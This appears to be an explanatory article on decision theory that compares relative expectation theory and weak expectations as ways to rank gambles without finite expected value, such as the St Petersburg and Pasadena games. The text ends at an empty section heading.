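# Relative expectation theory and weak expectations: ranking gambles that have no expected value

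## Gambles that expected value cannot rank

Relative expectation theory and weak expectations are two methods for comparing gambles that the usual rule of decision theory cannot rank. The philosophers Mark Colyvan and Kenny Easwaran proposed them in 2008. Colyvan's relative expectation theory compares two gambles by the expected difference between their payoffs, and Easwaran's method of weak expectations values a gamble by what its average payoff approaches over many plays. The case for either method depends on a handful of games that the usual rule cannot handle.

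A gamble is any option whose payoff depends on chance. Its expected value is the sum of its possible payoffs, each multiplied by its probability, and the usual rule is to choose the gamble with the highest expected value. For example, a bet on a fair coin that pays 10 on heads and loses 4 on tails has an expected value of 1/2 × 10 − 1/2 × 4 = 3, so it is better than a sure 2 and worse than a sure 4.

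A gamble's expected value is the sum of its outcomes' values, each multiplied by its probability. When the sum has infinitely many terms, their order can change the total, so Meacham (2019), in *Difference Minimizing Theory*, assigns a gamble a finite expected value only if the sum is the same number in every order. If the sum grows past every number whatever the order, Meacham, like many others, calls the expected value infinite. The problem is how to rank two gambles whose expected values are infinite or do not exist.

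### Four games on one coin

Someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. Let n be the number of tosses this takes. Each value of n has probability 1/2^n, so n = 1 has probability 1/2 and n = 2 has probability 1/4. The coin could land tails forever, but that has probability zero. Four games use this one coin and differ only in what they pay.

| Game | Payoff | n = 1 | n = 2 | n = 3 | n = 4 | n = 5 |
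|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 1/2^n | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/16 | 1/32 |
| St Petersburg | 2^n | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| Petrograd | 2^n + 1 | 3 | 5 | 9 | 17 | 33 |
| Pasadena | (−1)^(n−1) · 2^n/n | 2 | −2 | 8/3 | −4 | 32/5 |
| Altadena | Pasadena + 1 | 3 | −1 | 11/3 | −3 | 37/5 |

The payoffs are amounts of value, not of money, and they have no upper limit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* recounts that Nicolaus Bernoulli posed the first version of the St Petersburg problem in 1713, and that Gabriel Cramer and Daniel Bernoulli both answered it by observing that an extra coin matters less to someone who is already rich. This answer works for the original prizes, but in 1934 Karl Menger pointed out that larger prizes can make up for the player's diminishing interest in money, and modern versions of the game pay in units of value. If value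 itself had upper and lower limits, every gamble would have a finite expected value and the problem would go away. But further improvements would eventually count for almost nothing, which Alan Hájek, a philosopher of probability, told 80,000 Hours he finds especially hard to accept when the value is spread over a growing population.

### Infinity against infinity

The St Petersburg game pays 2 with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8, and so on. Each outcome adds exactly 1 to the expected value, which is therefore 1 + 1 + 1 + ..., or infinite. This is already odd, since the game pays 4 or less three times out of four and can never pay an infinite amount.

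Hájek is willing to accept the infinite value. His argument starts with a shortened St Petersburg game that pays nothing if heads has not come up by the tenth toss. This game has an expected value of 10. The full game always pays at least as much and sometimes pays more, so it must be worth more than 10. The same reasoning with a cutoff at the eleventh toss puts the full game above 11, and later cutoffs put it above every finite number.

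The main problem for comparing gambles is that the Petrograd game has the same infinite expected value as the St Petersburg game, even though it pays 1 more however the coin falls. The terms in Petrograd's expected value are 1 1/2, 1 1/4, 1 1/8 and so on, while each St Petersburg term is 1. After ten terms, the Petrograd sum is about 10.999 and the St Petersburg sum is 10. The difference never exceeds 1, and both sums grow to infinity, so expected value ranks the games equally.

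Decision theorists call this relation statewise dominance. A state is one way the chance events can turn out, such as "first heads on toss 3". One gamble statewise dominates another if it pays more in every state. The relation depends on both games using the same coin. If they used separate coins, Petrograd might pay 3 when St Petersburg pays 64.

Even then, Petrograd is the better game because it stochastically dominates St Petersburg. This means that it gives at least as high a probability of reaching every payoff level, and a higher probability for some level. For instance, Petrograd is certain to pay at least 3, while St Petersburg does so only half the time. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives another example, the Moscow game, which pays 2^n like St Petersburg but uses a coin that lands heads only 40% of the time. Long runs of tails are more likely, so the chance of winning at least 8 is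 36%, against 25% in St Petersburg. Both games again have infinite expected value. Meacham considers it nearly indisputable that a stochastically dominating gamble is better, although several authors have argued for giving up this principle.

### A sum that depends on the order

Pasadena fails in another way. Nover and Hájek (2004), in *Vexing Expectations*, introduced it as a game whose payoffs grow without limit and alternate between wins and losses. Multiply each payoff by its probability and the terms are

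1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + 1/5 − ...

Added in that order, they come to ln 2, the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.693. Now take the same terms but let two negative ones follow each positive one:

1 − 1/2 − 1/4 + 1/3 − 1/6 − 1/8 + 1/5 − 1/10 − 1/12 + ...

Every term of the original series still appears exactly once. But 1 − 1/2 is 1/2, 1/3 − 1/6 is 1/6, and 1/5 − 1/10 is 1/10, so the series reduces to 1/2 − 1/4 + 1/6 − 1/8 + ..., where each term is half the corresponding term in the original. The total is therefore half of ln 2, about 0.347.

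Mathematicians have known since Riemann that reordering the terms can produce any total, not just these two. To get 2, for example, we can start with the positive terms 1 + 1/3 + 1/5 + ..., the first eight of which add up to about 2.02. Subtracting 1/2 leaves about 1.52, and adding the next thirteen positive terms brings the total back above 2. We then subtract 1/4 and continue in the same way. The sum of the positive terms grows without limit, so we can always get back above 2, and every term is eventually used. Because the terms shrink towards zero, the total swings less and less around 2. The same method works for any other target, and variants of it send the total to plus or minus infinity.

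Nover and Hájek illustrate the difficulty with a stack of cards, one for each possible outcome, showing what the player wins or loses. Someone drops the cards and picks them up in a different order. The game is the same, since each outcome keeps its payoff and probability, but adding up the cards from the top now gives a different number. Pasadena therefore has no expected value on the definition above. Altadena has none either, although its sum in toss order is 1 + ln 2. So expected value gives no reason to choose Altadena over Pasadena, even though Altadena pays 1 more in every state.

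### Why a tiny chance is enough

One might dismiss this problem because nobody is going to offer anyone a Pasadena game. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey made a similar point about the St Petersburg game, remarking that anyone who offers it is a liar, because no bank could cover the prizes.

The problem also affects gambles that have only a small chance of leading to Pasadena. Consider a gamble that almost always pays 100 but has a one-in-a-billion chance of leading to Pasadena instead. Pasadena's positive terms have an infinite sum, and a billionth of an infinite sum is still infinite. The negative terms behave in the same way. So the whole gamble has no expected value, whatever else it contains. Now compare it with a gamble that has the same chance of Pasadena but otherwise pays 1. Almost anybody would take the first, but expected value cannot rank them. Wilkinson (2026), in *The Unexpected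 Value of the Future*, adds that such a gamble is not even equally good as itself by expected value, since it has no number to compare.

One way out is to give the Pasadena game a probability of exactly zero. Hájek poses a dilemma using the St Petersburg game. Someone who gives the game any chance has expectations too wild to act on, while someone who gives it none claims a certainty that the evidence does not support. Wilkinson is less sure that ruling the game out is so bad, since people may know that nobody will ever play it. Keeping an open mind about every possible outcome is also different from keeping an open mind about every possible probability distribution over outcomes. The mere possibility of a Pasadena game is therefore a rather weak reason for alarm, and Wilkinson bases the practical case on a model of the distant future instead.

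### What the standard axioms permit

Decision theorists usually derive the expected value rule from axioms about preference. In von Neumann and Morgenstern's classical version, preferences must put all gambles in a consistent order. By Independence, mixing two gambles with the same third gamble, in the same proportion, never changes which is better. By the Archimedean principle, every gamble must be exactly as good as some sure payoff. One might hope that these axioms settle the value of the Pasadena game even though the sum does not.

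The axioms of expected utility theory do not settle the values of the Pasadena, Altadena and St Petersburg games. Terrence Fine (2008), in *Evaluating the Pasadena, Altadena, and St Petersburg Gambles*, showed that one can assign any finite values to these games and remain consistent with the expected values of all gambles that have finite ones. The independence axiom constrains values through mixtures of gambles, and no finite mixture of gambles with finite expected values produces Pasadena, so their values do not constrain its value. A person could value Pasadena at 100, Altadena at −50 and St Petersburg at 3 without breaking an axiom. Sprenger and Heesen, in *The Bounded Strength of Weak Expectations*, call the freedom to put Pasadena above Altadena "arguably weird".

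Hájek and Nover (2008), in *Complex Expectations*, took Fine's result as a reductio of the standard theory. On their view, axioms that permit a preference for the game that pays 1 less in every state are too weak, and decision theory needs new ones. This seems right, and stochastic dominance is the obvious axiom to add. But Goodsell (2025), in *Symmetries of Value*, points out that dominance, together with the ordinary treatment of gambles with finitely many outcomes, makes St Petersburg better than every sure payoff, as the shortened games show. A theory that accepts both must therefore give up the Archimedean principle and cannot give St Petersburg one of Fine's finite values.

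Dominance is much less useful for the Pasadena game. If all the wins after some toss are cancelled, the remaining game has an expected value of minus infinity, and if the losses are cancelled instead, the expected value is plus infinity. Dominance places the Pasadena game between these two, which does not narrow down its value. Hájek and Nover had already suggested, in *Perplexing Expectations* (2006), that further axioms might be needed to determine that value.

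### Is there a natural order?

In *Putting Expectations in Order*, Alan Baker (2007) argues that standard decision theory gives several conflicting answers for Pasadena rather than none, and that the theory should be sensitive to the order of the terms. He thinks the difficulty comes from forgetting that order. The order of the coin tosses is an obvious candidate for the right one. If we add the terms in that order, Pasadena is worth ln 2, Altadena is worth 1 more, and the order of the dropped cards doesn't matter.

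The order of the tosses, however, is a feature of the device that produces the payoffs, and another device can produce the same payoffs with the same probabilities. Suppose a row of spinners replaces the coin. The first spinner ends the game half the time and pays 2. If play continues, the second ends it half the time, and the player loses 2. The third ends it a quarter of the time, with a loss of 4, and the fourth ends it two thirds of the time and pays 8/3. The overall chances of these four results are 1/2, 1/4, 1/16 and 1/8, as in the Pasadena game, and further spinners can supply the rest. But the −4 comes before the 8/3. If the spinners are arranged to match the series that has two negative terms after each positive one, adding the terms in spinner order gives half of ln 2.

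Anyone who uses the natural order to set the value must therefore say that the spinner game is worth about half as much as the coin game, though both give the same chance of every payoff. That violates stochastic equivalence, the principle that gambles with the same probabilities of the same payoffs are equally good. Some devices also have no natural order. For example, the game can be settled by a single dart thrown at a line, with half the line assigned to the first outcome, a quarter to the second and so on.

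Baker also describes a game that has no value even when its terms are summed in toss order. The Alternating St Petersburg game pays (−2)^n, so the possible payoffs are a loss of 2, a win of 4, a loss of 8, and so on. Weighted by their probabilities, these give the series −1 + 1 − 1 + 1 − ..., whose running total alternates between −1 and 0 forever. None of this shows that ln 2 is the wrong value for the Pasadena game, and Goodsell notes that several apparently unrelated principles lead to it. But if ln 2 is the right value, the order in which the coin is tossed should not be the reason.

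### Three tests for a repair

Any replacement for the usual rule should at least agree with expected value wherever a finite expected value exists. For example, it should still value the coin bet at 3 and therefore rank it above a sure 2.

It should also respect dominance by ranking Petrograd above St Petersburg and Altadena above Pasadena when the games being compared use the same coin tosses, and preferably when they do not. One could easily meet both demands by keeping expected value and adding dominance as a separate rule. In *No Expectations*, Colyvan (2006) recommended something like this, arguing that dominance reasoning can largely make up for the limits of the standard theory.

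The remaining test is that a repair should give an answer when the right answer is obvious. This is the loosest of the three tests, since people will disagree about what is obvious, but some cases are hard to dispute. One is what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the Petrogradskij game. It is the same as Petrograd except that if the first heads comes on toss 100, the player gets 1 less than in St Petersburg instead of 1 more. The Petrogradskij game is better than St Petersburg in every state except that one, which has a probability of about one in 10^30. But because of that state, neither game dominates the other, statewise or stochastically. Both also have infinite expected value, so expected value and dominance together cannot rank them.

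## Comparing two gambles by their expected difference

Colyvan's relative expectation theory ranks the Petrogradskij game above St Petersburg, which expected value and dominance together could not do. The trick is to subtract before adding. Instead of adding up each game on its own, Colyvan's method first takes the difference between the games in each state, and those differences are often small enough to have a sum. It works like this:

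1. List the states, using the same list for both gambles.
2. In each state, subtract the second gamble's payoff from the first gamble's.
3. Multiply each difference by the probability of its state.
4. Add up the results. Prefer the first gamble if the total is positive and the second if it is negative.

The total is the relative expectation of the first gamble over the second. Like an expected value, it is defined only if the terms add up to the same sum in every order.

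When Petrograd and St Petersburg use the same coin, Petrograd pays 1 more in every state, so its relative expectation over St Petersburg is 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ... = 1. Altadena against Pasadena gives the same sum, because subtracting the payoffs in each state cancels what the two games share before the sum is taken. In the Petrogradskij game, the difference is −1 instead of 1 when the first heads comes on toss 100, which lowers the total by 2/2^100 to just below 1.

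If both gambles have finite expected values, their relative expectation is the difference between those values. For example, a bet on a fair coin pays 10 on heads and loses 4 on tails, and the alternative is a sure 2. The bet yields 8 more than the alternative on heads and 6 less on tails, so the relative expectation is ½(8) + ½(−6) = 1. The expected values, 3 and 2, also differ by 1.

The method ranks two gambles against each other without assigning a value to either. For example, someone with a ticket for the St Petersburg game should pay any amount less than 1 to swap it for a Petrograd ticket.

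Colyvan's original version also requires the total to be finite. Suppose a game always pays twice as much as St Petersburg. The difference in state n is 2^n and the state's probability is 1/2^n, so the total is 1 + 1 + 1 + ..., and the original version cannot rank the two games even though one always pays more. Meacham fixes this by extending the theory to allow totals of plus or minus infinity. The extended version also ranks St Petersburg above a guaranteed 100. The first six differences are negative, from −98 to −36, but all the later ones are positive and their probability-weighted sum is infinite.

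### When the states do not line up

Two gambles often depend on different chance events. In *Making Ado Without Expectations*, Colyvan and Hájek (2016) compare a bet that pays 5 if a coin lands heads with a bet that pays 6 if a die lands on an even number. "Heads" is a state for one bet and "even" is a state for the other, so the payoffs can't yet be subtracted state by state. Meacham solves this by using a longer list of states that covers both the coin and the die. There are four combinations, each with probability 1/4, and the differences are −1, 5, −6 and 0. Weighted by probability, they sum to −1/2, which matches the difference between the expected values, 2.5 and 3.

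Taking the expected difference doesn't work when Altadena and Pasadena use separate coins. Each state then consists of one result for each coin. Half the time, Pasadena's coin lands heads on the first toss and Pasadena pays 2. In those states alone, the difference is Altadena's payoff minus 2, and Altadena's gains and losses both have infinite sums. The expected difference is therefore undefined, and the method cannot rank the games. It cannot even rank two Pasadena games on separate coins as equal. This is clearly a fault, because if Altadena is better when the games share a coin, it is hard to see why using separate coins should matter.

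The method also fails when your choice changes the probabilities. In Meacham's example, you choose between two bets on a coin that your friend Smith will toss. The big bet wins 2 on tails and loses 2 on heads, and the small bet wins or loses 1. If you take the big bet, Smith will toss a coin with a two-thirds chance of tails. If you take the small one, Smith will toss a fair coin. The expected values are 2/3 and 0, so you should take the big bet. But step 3 requires a single probability of tails, and here there are two. The fair coin's probabilities give a difference of 0 and the biased coin's give 1/3, but the correct difference is 2/3. This fault is worse than the last one because ordinary expected value handles the case correctly. Causal decision theorists avoid the problem because they give each state a single probability whatever the agent chooses.

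The method cannot, however, compare Pasadena with a sure 0. Subtracting 0 changes nothing, so the relative expectation would be Pasadena's own expected value, which does not exist. Meacham counts this as a milder problem because the right answer is unclear, and Wilkinson reports that other authors who noticed the gap accepted it. But the gap is wide, since the method also cannot determine whether to pay a million for a Pasadena ticket, or whether to accept a million to take one.

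### Matching payoffs by rank

All of these problems except the last come from pairing payoffs by state. Colyvan and Hájek suggest pairing states that have the same probability instead. For example, they would pair "first heads on toss 3" for one coin with the same result for the other. This gives the right answer for Altadena and Pasadena played on two separate coins. But Meacham points out that it stops working if one coin is very slightly biased, because the probabilities no longer match. Such a small bias should hardly affect the choice.

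Meacham's own proposal, Difference Minimizing Theory, ignores states altogether. It lines up each gamble's payoffs from worst to best and compares payoffs that are equally far along. (Wilkinson credits this version to Colyvan and Hájek as well.) Write v_A(P) for gamble A's payoff at quantile P, that is, a fraction P of the way up its distribution. In St Petersburg, v(P) is 2 for P up to 1/2, then 4 up to 3/4, then 8 up to 7/8, and so on. The relative expectation of A over B becomes

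∫₀¹ [v_A(P) − v_B(P)] dP,

which is the area between the two curves, counted as negative wherever B is ahead.

Pasadena's losses have a total probability of 1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + ... = 1/3, so they fill the bottom third of its distribution. There is no worst loss, but every payoff still has a definite place in the order. The middle of the comparison with Altadena looks like this:

| Part of the distribution | Pasadena | Altadena | Difference |
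|---|---|---|---|
| 1/48 to 1/12 | −4 | −3 | 1 |
| 1/12 to 1/3 | −2 | −1 | 1 |
| 1/3 to 5/6 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 5/6 to 23/24 | 8/3 | 11/3 | 1 |

The difference is 1 everywhere, so the area is 1, regardless of the number of coins. The method also gives the right answer for Smith's bets. The big bet is behind by 1 for the bottom third, ahead by 3 from there to the halfway point, and ahead by 1 for the top half, so the total is −1/3 + 1/2 + 1/2 = 2/3.

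Lining up payoffs this way minimizes the area between the curves, and so minimizes the cases where an infinite gain has to be set against an infinite loss. It also guarantees stochastic equivalence, since two gambles with the same chances of the same payoffs have the same curve. If one gamble stochastically dominates another, its curve is never lower and is sometimes higher, so it always ranks higher. The Moscow game therefore ranks above St Petersburg, whichever coins they use.

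The comparison between the Pasadena game and a sure 0 remains unsettled, because the area between Pasadena's curve and a flat line at 0 is infinite both above and below the line. Meacham's full theory handles this case using Easwaran's principal values, which are calculated by leaving out differences above some size and then letting that size grow.

### Double or nothing

Suppose that a player in the St Petersburg game can toss a second fair coin, which doubles the prize on heads and wipes it out on tails. If the prize is 8, the player gets 16 or 0, which average to 8. The bet is equally fair for every other prize, so it seems that it should make no difference whether the player agrees in advance to take it. But the two games have different distributions:

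| Payoff | 0 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| St Petersburg | 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/16 |
| Double or nothing | 1/2 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/16 |

The chance of 4, for example, is the chance that the first coin lands heads at once and the second coin then doubles the 2. That is 1/2 × 1/2, exactly the chance of 4 in the original game. The same goes for every larger prize. The games differ only in the bottom half of the distribution, where St Petersburg pays 2 and double or nothing pays 0. So quantile matching ranks double or nothing below the original game by 1/2 × 2 = 1. (Meacham gets 1/2, using prizes half as large.)

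This means that a player who doesn't yet know the prize should pay almost 1 to avoid the second coin, even though they know that once they learn the prize, whatever it is, they will think the second coin fair. The average of two gambles can also be better than both of them. Consider a mirror-image bet that doubles the prize on tails and pays nothing on heads. In every state the two bets' payoffs average out to the St Petersburg prize, but each bet is worse than St Petersburg by 1.

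Colyvan's original method does not have this consequence, because it cannot rank double or nothing against St Petersburg. When the first heads comes on toss n, the second coin adds or subtracts 2^n, and each of these results has probability 1/2^(n+1). The expected difference is therefore a sum of infinitely many terms of +1/2 and −1/2, which has no fixed total. But returning to the original method is not enough to avoid the problem, since anyone who accepts stochastic dominance must also prefer St Petersburg.

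Meacham accepts the result and rejects the intuition behind it. Replacing finitely many prizes with fair chances of double or nothing makes a gamble no better or worse, but here the second coin replaces infinitely many. We already have reason to doubt that infinitely many fair replacements leave a gamble equally good. A player who starts with a sure 1 and keeps betting everything at double or nothing makes only fair bets. After k bets, the player has 2^k with probability 1/2^k and otherwise has nothing. If the betting never stops, the player ends up with 0 with probability 1.

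This reply is good but perhaps incomplete. The ruined player bets the same money over and over, while the St Petersburg player makes only one bet, whatever the prize. One could accept that endless betting can turn 1 into 0 and still think that a single fair bet should do no harm, since it never does when expected values are finite.

### Can equal chances have unequal value?

The obvious alternative is to give up stochastic equivalence. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2009) proved in *Preference for Equivalent Random Variables* that stochastic equivalence is inconsistent with some other natural assumptions. With payoffs of 2^n, Meacham's simplified version of their argument works as follows.

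Let S be St Petersburg. Let D be St Petersburg followed by a second coin that doubles the prize on heads and replaces it with 2 on tails. Let E be the same with heads and tails swapped. All three games pay 2 with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4 and so on, so stochastic equivalence makes them equally good. We can also define gambles that pay the difference between two of these games. If the first heads comes on toss 3, the payoffs are:

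| | Second coin heads | Second coin tails |
|---|---|---|
| S | 8 | 8 |
| D | 16 | 2 |
| E | 2 | 16 |
| D − S | 8 | −6 |
| S − E | 6 | −8 |

Since D and S are equally good, the gamble D − S should be no better or worse than nothing. The same goes for S − E, so neither gamble should be better or worse than the other. But D − S pays exactly 2 more than S − E in both columns and for every other n, so it must be better.

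Meacham rejects the step that compares D − S with S − E by comparing each with nothing. Having no preference between two gambles can mean that they are equally good or that there is no fact about which is better. If they are equally good, adding a small bonus to one should make it better. But D − S combines infinite gains with infinite losses, so there is no reason to think that a small bonus would settle how it compares with nothing. If "no preference" covers cases like this, it is not transitive. For example, D − S becomes worse if D pays 0 instead of 2 on tails, yet there is no preference between either version and nothing.

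This reply has a drawback. Meacham's theory ranks D and S as exactly equal but assigns no value to D − S, the gamble on the difference between them, even though relative expectation theory began with the idea that we can compare two gambles by looking at their differences state by state.

Goodsell's theory conflicts more directly with the idea of ranking two gambles by their difference. On this theory, adding the same amount to every payoff of two gambles does not change their order, and turning every gain into an equal loss and every loss into an equal gain reverses it. The payoffs of D − S come in equally likely pairs that are symmetric around 1, such as 8 and −6. If D − S were better than a sure 1, flipping its payoffs around 1 would make it worse than a sure 1. But the flipped gamble has the same payoffs and probabilities, so D − S can't be better than a sure 1, and for the same reason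 it can't be worse. Since the theory compares every pair of gambles, D − S must be worth exactly 1, even though D and S are equally good.

Despite the oddities, keeping stochastic equivalence seems right. Meacham's best argument for it concerns someone who cares only about money. Only the probability of each sum should matter to this person, so someone who preferred D to S would have to care about something else.

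### What happens to Independence

Quantile matching on its own satisfies Independence. Mixing two gambles half and half with the same third gamble halves both the area where the first is ahead and the area where it is behind. The mixtures are therefore ranked in the same order as the original gambles, or left unranked if the originals were unranked.

Problems arise when a theory also ranks gambles with infinite gains and infinite losses. Wilkinson notes that Meacham's full theory violates Independence, and a simple case shows how. Let T be a game that pays at least v with probability 1/v, for every v from 1 upwards, so that its expected value is infinite. Let a fair coin decide whether the player wins or loses the amount that T pays. The gains and losses are symmetric, so the full theory ranks this gamble equal to a sure 0.

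We can mix each of these with an equal chance of T. The first mixture wins T's payoff with probability 3/4 and loses it with probability 1/4. The second gives an equal chance of T or 0. By Independence, the two mixtures should be equally good. If we line them up by quantile, the first mixture's lead in the top quarter cancels its deficit in the bottom quarter. But the first mixture is ahead throughout the middle half, by a total area of (1/4) ln 2 + (3/4) ln 1.5, or about 0.48. So the theory ranks the first mixture higher, even though the original gambles were equally good.

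According to a theorem in *Flummoxing expectations* (Wilkinson 2024), any theory that satisfies Independence in full generality violates at least one of several other conditions that together seem just as plausible. If that is right, violating Independence is not enough to rule a theory out, because every rival has a comparable defect.

A theory can still keep Independence. Goodsell keeps it in full, along with stochastic dominance, and proves that these principles are consistent with the assumptions about shifting and flipping payoffs. Together they also support Colyvan's original method wherever it gives an answer. By Wilkinson's theorem, such a theory must violate one of the other conditions, so the choice depends on whether that condition is easier to give up than Independence.

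## Valuing one gamble by its long-run average

Relative expectation theory cannot compare the Pasadena game with a sure 0, but repeated play offers a way to do so. After many plays, the average payoff per play is very probably close to 0.69. Easwaran (2008), in *Strong and weak expectations*, suggested that this long-run average constrains what a single play is worth.

### Two laws of large numbers

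Suppose a gamble has a finite expected value, and you play it n times, independently, and divide your total payoff by n. According to the weak law of large numbers, the probability that this average is within a given margin of the expected value, such as 0.01, goes to 1 as n grows. According to the strong law, if you keep playing forever, the average will, with probability 1, eventually come within that margin and stay there.

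An average can behave as the weak law describes without ever settling permanently near its target. It may keep straying forever, but less and less often, so that at any particular late play it is very probably close to the target.

A gamble's weak expectation is the number that its average payoff over repeated plays gets close to with probability approaching 1. Its strong expectation is the number that this average converges to with probability 1. Vallentyne and Lauwers (2014), in *Decision theory without finite standard expected value*, point out that a gamble has a finite strong expectation exactly when it has a finite expected value, so strong expectations don't help to value the Pasadena game. Weak expectations also equal the expected value whenever it is finite, but some gambles without a finite expected value have them too.

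Easwaran argues for using weak expectations by considering ticket prices. If you buy enough Pasadena tickets at 0.8 each, you will very probably end up behind, and the probability approaches 1 as you keep playing. At 0.6 each, you will very probably end up ahead. Easwaran argues that since every play is the same gamble, the price that separates losing from winning in the long run should also guide a single play. Fine showed that the standard axioms allow this.

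### A test in two steps

Vallentyne and Lauwers take the standard test for a weak expectation from textbooks by William Feller and Rick Durrett:

1. Multiply n by the probability of a payoff larger than n in size, whether a win or a loss. The result must go to 0 as n grows.
2. Replace every payoff larger than n in size with 0 and work out the expected value. The result must approach a fixed number as n grows, and that number is the weak expectation.

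The product in step 1 is the expected number of payoffs larger than n in n plays. A single payoff of that size moves the average by more than 1, so such payoffs have to become rare as n grows.

In the Pasadena game, the payoff for a first heads on toss k has size 2^k/k. From k = 2 onwards, the probability of a payoff of larger size is 1/2^k, so the size times this probability is 1/k, which goes to 0. (Between one payoff size and the next, the product rises, but never above 2/(k + 1).) For step 2, the payoffs up to this size contribute 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − ... up to the 1/k term, and this sum approaches ln 2. The Pasadena game therefore has a weak expectation of ln 2, or about 0.693.

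Adding the terms in toss order gives the same number, but for a different reason. The test adds payoffs in order of size, so a row of spinners with the same payoffs and probabilities also gets ln 2. Altadena always pays 1 more, which raises every average by 1, so its weak expectation is 1 + ln 2. It ranks above Pasadena even if the two games use separate coins. A small chance of Pasadena also no longer leaves a gamble without a value. A gamble that pays 100 except for a one-in-a-billion chance of Pasadena has a weak expectation just under 100. If it otherwise pays 1, its weak expectation is just under 1.

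### How long is the long run?

The average converges very slowly. Take a million plays and count only payoffs of up to a million in size, which occur when the first heads comes within 24 tosses. Their mean square is the sum of 2^k/k² for k from 1 to 24, or about 64,350. Dividing by a million gives the average a variance of about 0.064 and a standard deviation of about 0.25, which is large compared with 0.69. This calculation leaves out the roughly 6% chance that at least one payoff is more than a million in size.

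Most runs come closer than 0.25, because almost half of the variance comes from the loss of about 700,000 on toss 24, which occurs in only about one run in seventeen. But playing longer hardly reduces the error. The same calculation gives 0.24 after a billion plays and 0.19 after a trillion. For an ordinary bet, a thousand times as many plays would cut the error by a factor of about 32.

The strong law fails because payoffs large enough to move the average substantially keep occurring, however long the game is played. Between play number 2^k/k and play number 2^(k+1)/(k + 1) there are roughly 2^k/k plays. Each has a 1/2^k chance of a payoff larger than the number of plays so far, so we should expect about 1/k such payoffs in this stretch. The sum of 1/k over all the stretches is infinite, and the plays are independent, so with probability 1 there are infinitely many of these payoffs, each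 moving the average by about 1 or more. Sprenger and Heesen report a stronger result, proved by Easwaran, that with probability 1 the average eventually takes arbitrarily high and arbitrarily low values, such as a million and minus a million.

### The St Petersburg game

The St Petersburg game fails both steps. The chance of a payoff larger than 2^k is 1/2^k, so the product in step 1 keeps returning to 1. The payoffs up to 2^k have an expected value of k, which grows without limit. *Lecture 19 — Truncation Methods and Infinite-Mean Laws of Large Numbers* shows that the average payoff per play also grows, roughly as the base-2 logarithm of the number of plays. It is about 10 after a thousand plays and about 20 after a million.

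The game therefore has no finite weak expectation. Vallentyne and Lauwers extend the definition so that a gamble has an infinite weak expectation if its average becomes ever more likely to exceed any given number. This ranks the St Petersburg game above every sure payoff, as dominance reasoning does.

Russell and Isaacs (2020), in *Infinite Prospects*, argue that people who rank the game this way have a problem, because no possible outcome is exactly as good for them as the game. Every finite payoff is worse than the game. Anything better than every finite payoff, such as a priceless artwork, is better than the game, since the game is certain to pay a finite amount.

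These people also violate Countable Independence, which extends the Independence principle to mixtures of infinitely many gambles. Suppose a random draw with infinitely many possible results decides which gamble you play next. If we replace each of these gambles with one at least as good, the whole must be at least as good as before, and if any replacement is better, the whole must be better. We can treat the St Petersburg game as a draw that leads to a sure payoff of 2, 4, 8 and so on. If we replace each sure payoff with a fresh St Petersburg game, which is better, the result is still a St Petersburg game, so Countable Independence implies that the game is better than itself.

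Russell and Isaacs illustrate the practical harm with a character called Lin, who holds one St Petersburg ticket and can swap it for another plus $100. The trip to make the swap costs $50, which seems worth it. On arrival, Lin learns that the other ticket has won $16. Her own unplayed ticket is still worth more to her than any finite sum, so she keeps it and goes home $50 poorer. She would have done the same whatever the other ticket had won.

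The Pasadena game creates a similar conflict. If we group its results in toss order, as 1 − 1/2, 1/3 − 1/4 and so on, every group has a positive expected value, so by Countable Independence the game is better than a sure 0. But we can also group each win with enough losses to outweigh it, starting with 1 − 1/2 − 1/4 − 1/6 − 1/8. Then every group has a negative expected value, so the game is worse than a sure 0.

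Russell and Isaacs cite Colyvan's 2008 paper and a later one by Easwaran in a list of alternative theories, but discuss neither method. Their argument challenges anyone who sets no limit on value and accepts dominance, whichever method that person prefers, though they are unsure about the argument themselves. In an example they borrow, Methuselah would give up a dollar for any chance, however small, of a long enough extension to his life. This preference seems perfectly reasonable, yet it is enough to create a St Petersburg game measured in years.

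### From many plays to one

Easwaran's argument moves from "you will very probably end up behind" to "you should not pay this price". Sprenger and Heesen object that this ignores some outcomes merely because they are improbable, when improbable outcomes are what make the Pasadena game strange. After enough plays, the average payoff is 99.9% likely to be near ln 2, but that average is itself a gamble with no expected value. If we may ignore the least probable outcomes, we could ignore the worst 0.1%, which leaves a gamble with an infinite expected value, or the best 0.1%, which leaves one with an expected value of negative infinity.

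Sprenger and Heesen object that requiring us to trim both ends evenly assumes what the argument was supposed to prove, that one way of ignoring outcomes is the right one. It does not help that the average is probably close to ln 2 for every larger number of plays, because the same trimming works for each of those numbers.

The price argument does not seem to establish ln 2 by itself. But Goodsell derives the same value without appealing to repeated play, using the principles about shifting and flipping payoffs together with a continuity assumption.

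Sprenger and Heesen find a better use for weak expectations by assuming that payoffs are in money and that the value of money has upper and lower limits. They prove that as the number of plays grows, the price each person puts on the average payoff approaches the weak expectation, even if people value money very differently. This happens because the limits let an improbable extreme payoff add or subtract only a little value. The result does not extend to a single play, and people may still disagree about what one play is worth.

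They defend the limits partly by arguing that 10^50 dollars and 10^100 dollars buy the same things. They also argue that without limits, a rational person would give up a long and happy life for a one-in-10^100 chance of something even better. Russell and Isaacs distrust intuitions about such large numbers, citing an experiment in which one group of people would pay no more to save 20,000 birds than another would pay to save 2,000.

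*Expectations and choiceworthiness* (Alexander 2011) uses a modified Pasadena game to argue that a weak expectation can be a very poor measure of what one play is worth, and that we need more information about a game before relying on its weak expectation. A different modification, from Vallentyne and Lauwers, shows how much the long-run average can differ from the value of a single play. If every win in the Pasadena game is increased by 1%, the game still passes step 1, but the extra winnings add 0.01 × (1 + 1/3 + 1/5 + ...), which is infinite, so the weak expectation goes from 0.69 to infinity.

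Among payoffs of up to a million in size, however, the increase adds only about 0.02 to the expected value. n would need more than 10^25 digits for the expected value in step 2 to reach even 1. Vallentyne and Lauwers accept the infinite value. In their defence, ordinary expected values may also depend on outcomes that nobody will live to see. But expected value has the support of axioms as well as the long run, and a long run this long seems a weak reason to pay a fortune for one ticket.

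### Games whose average never narrows

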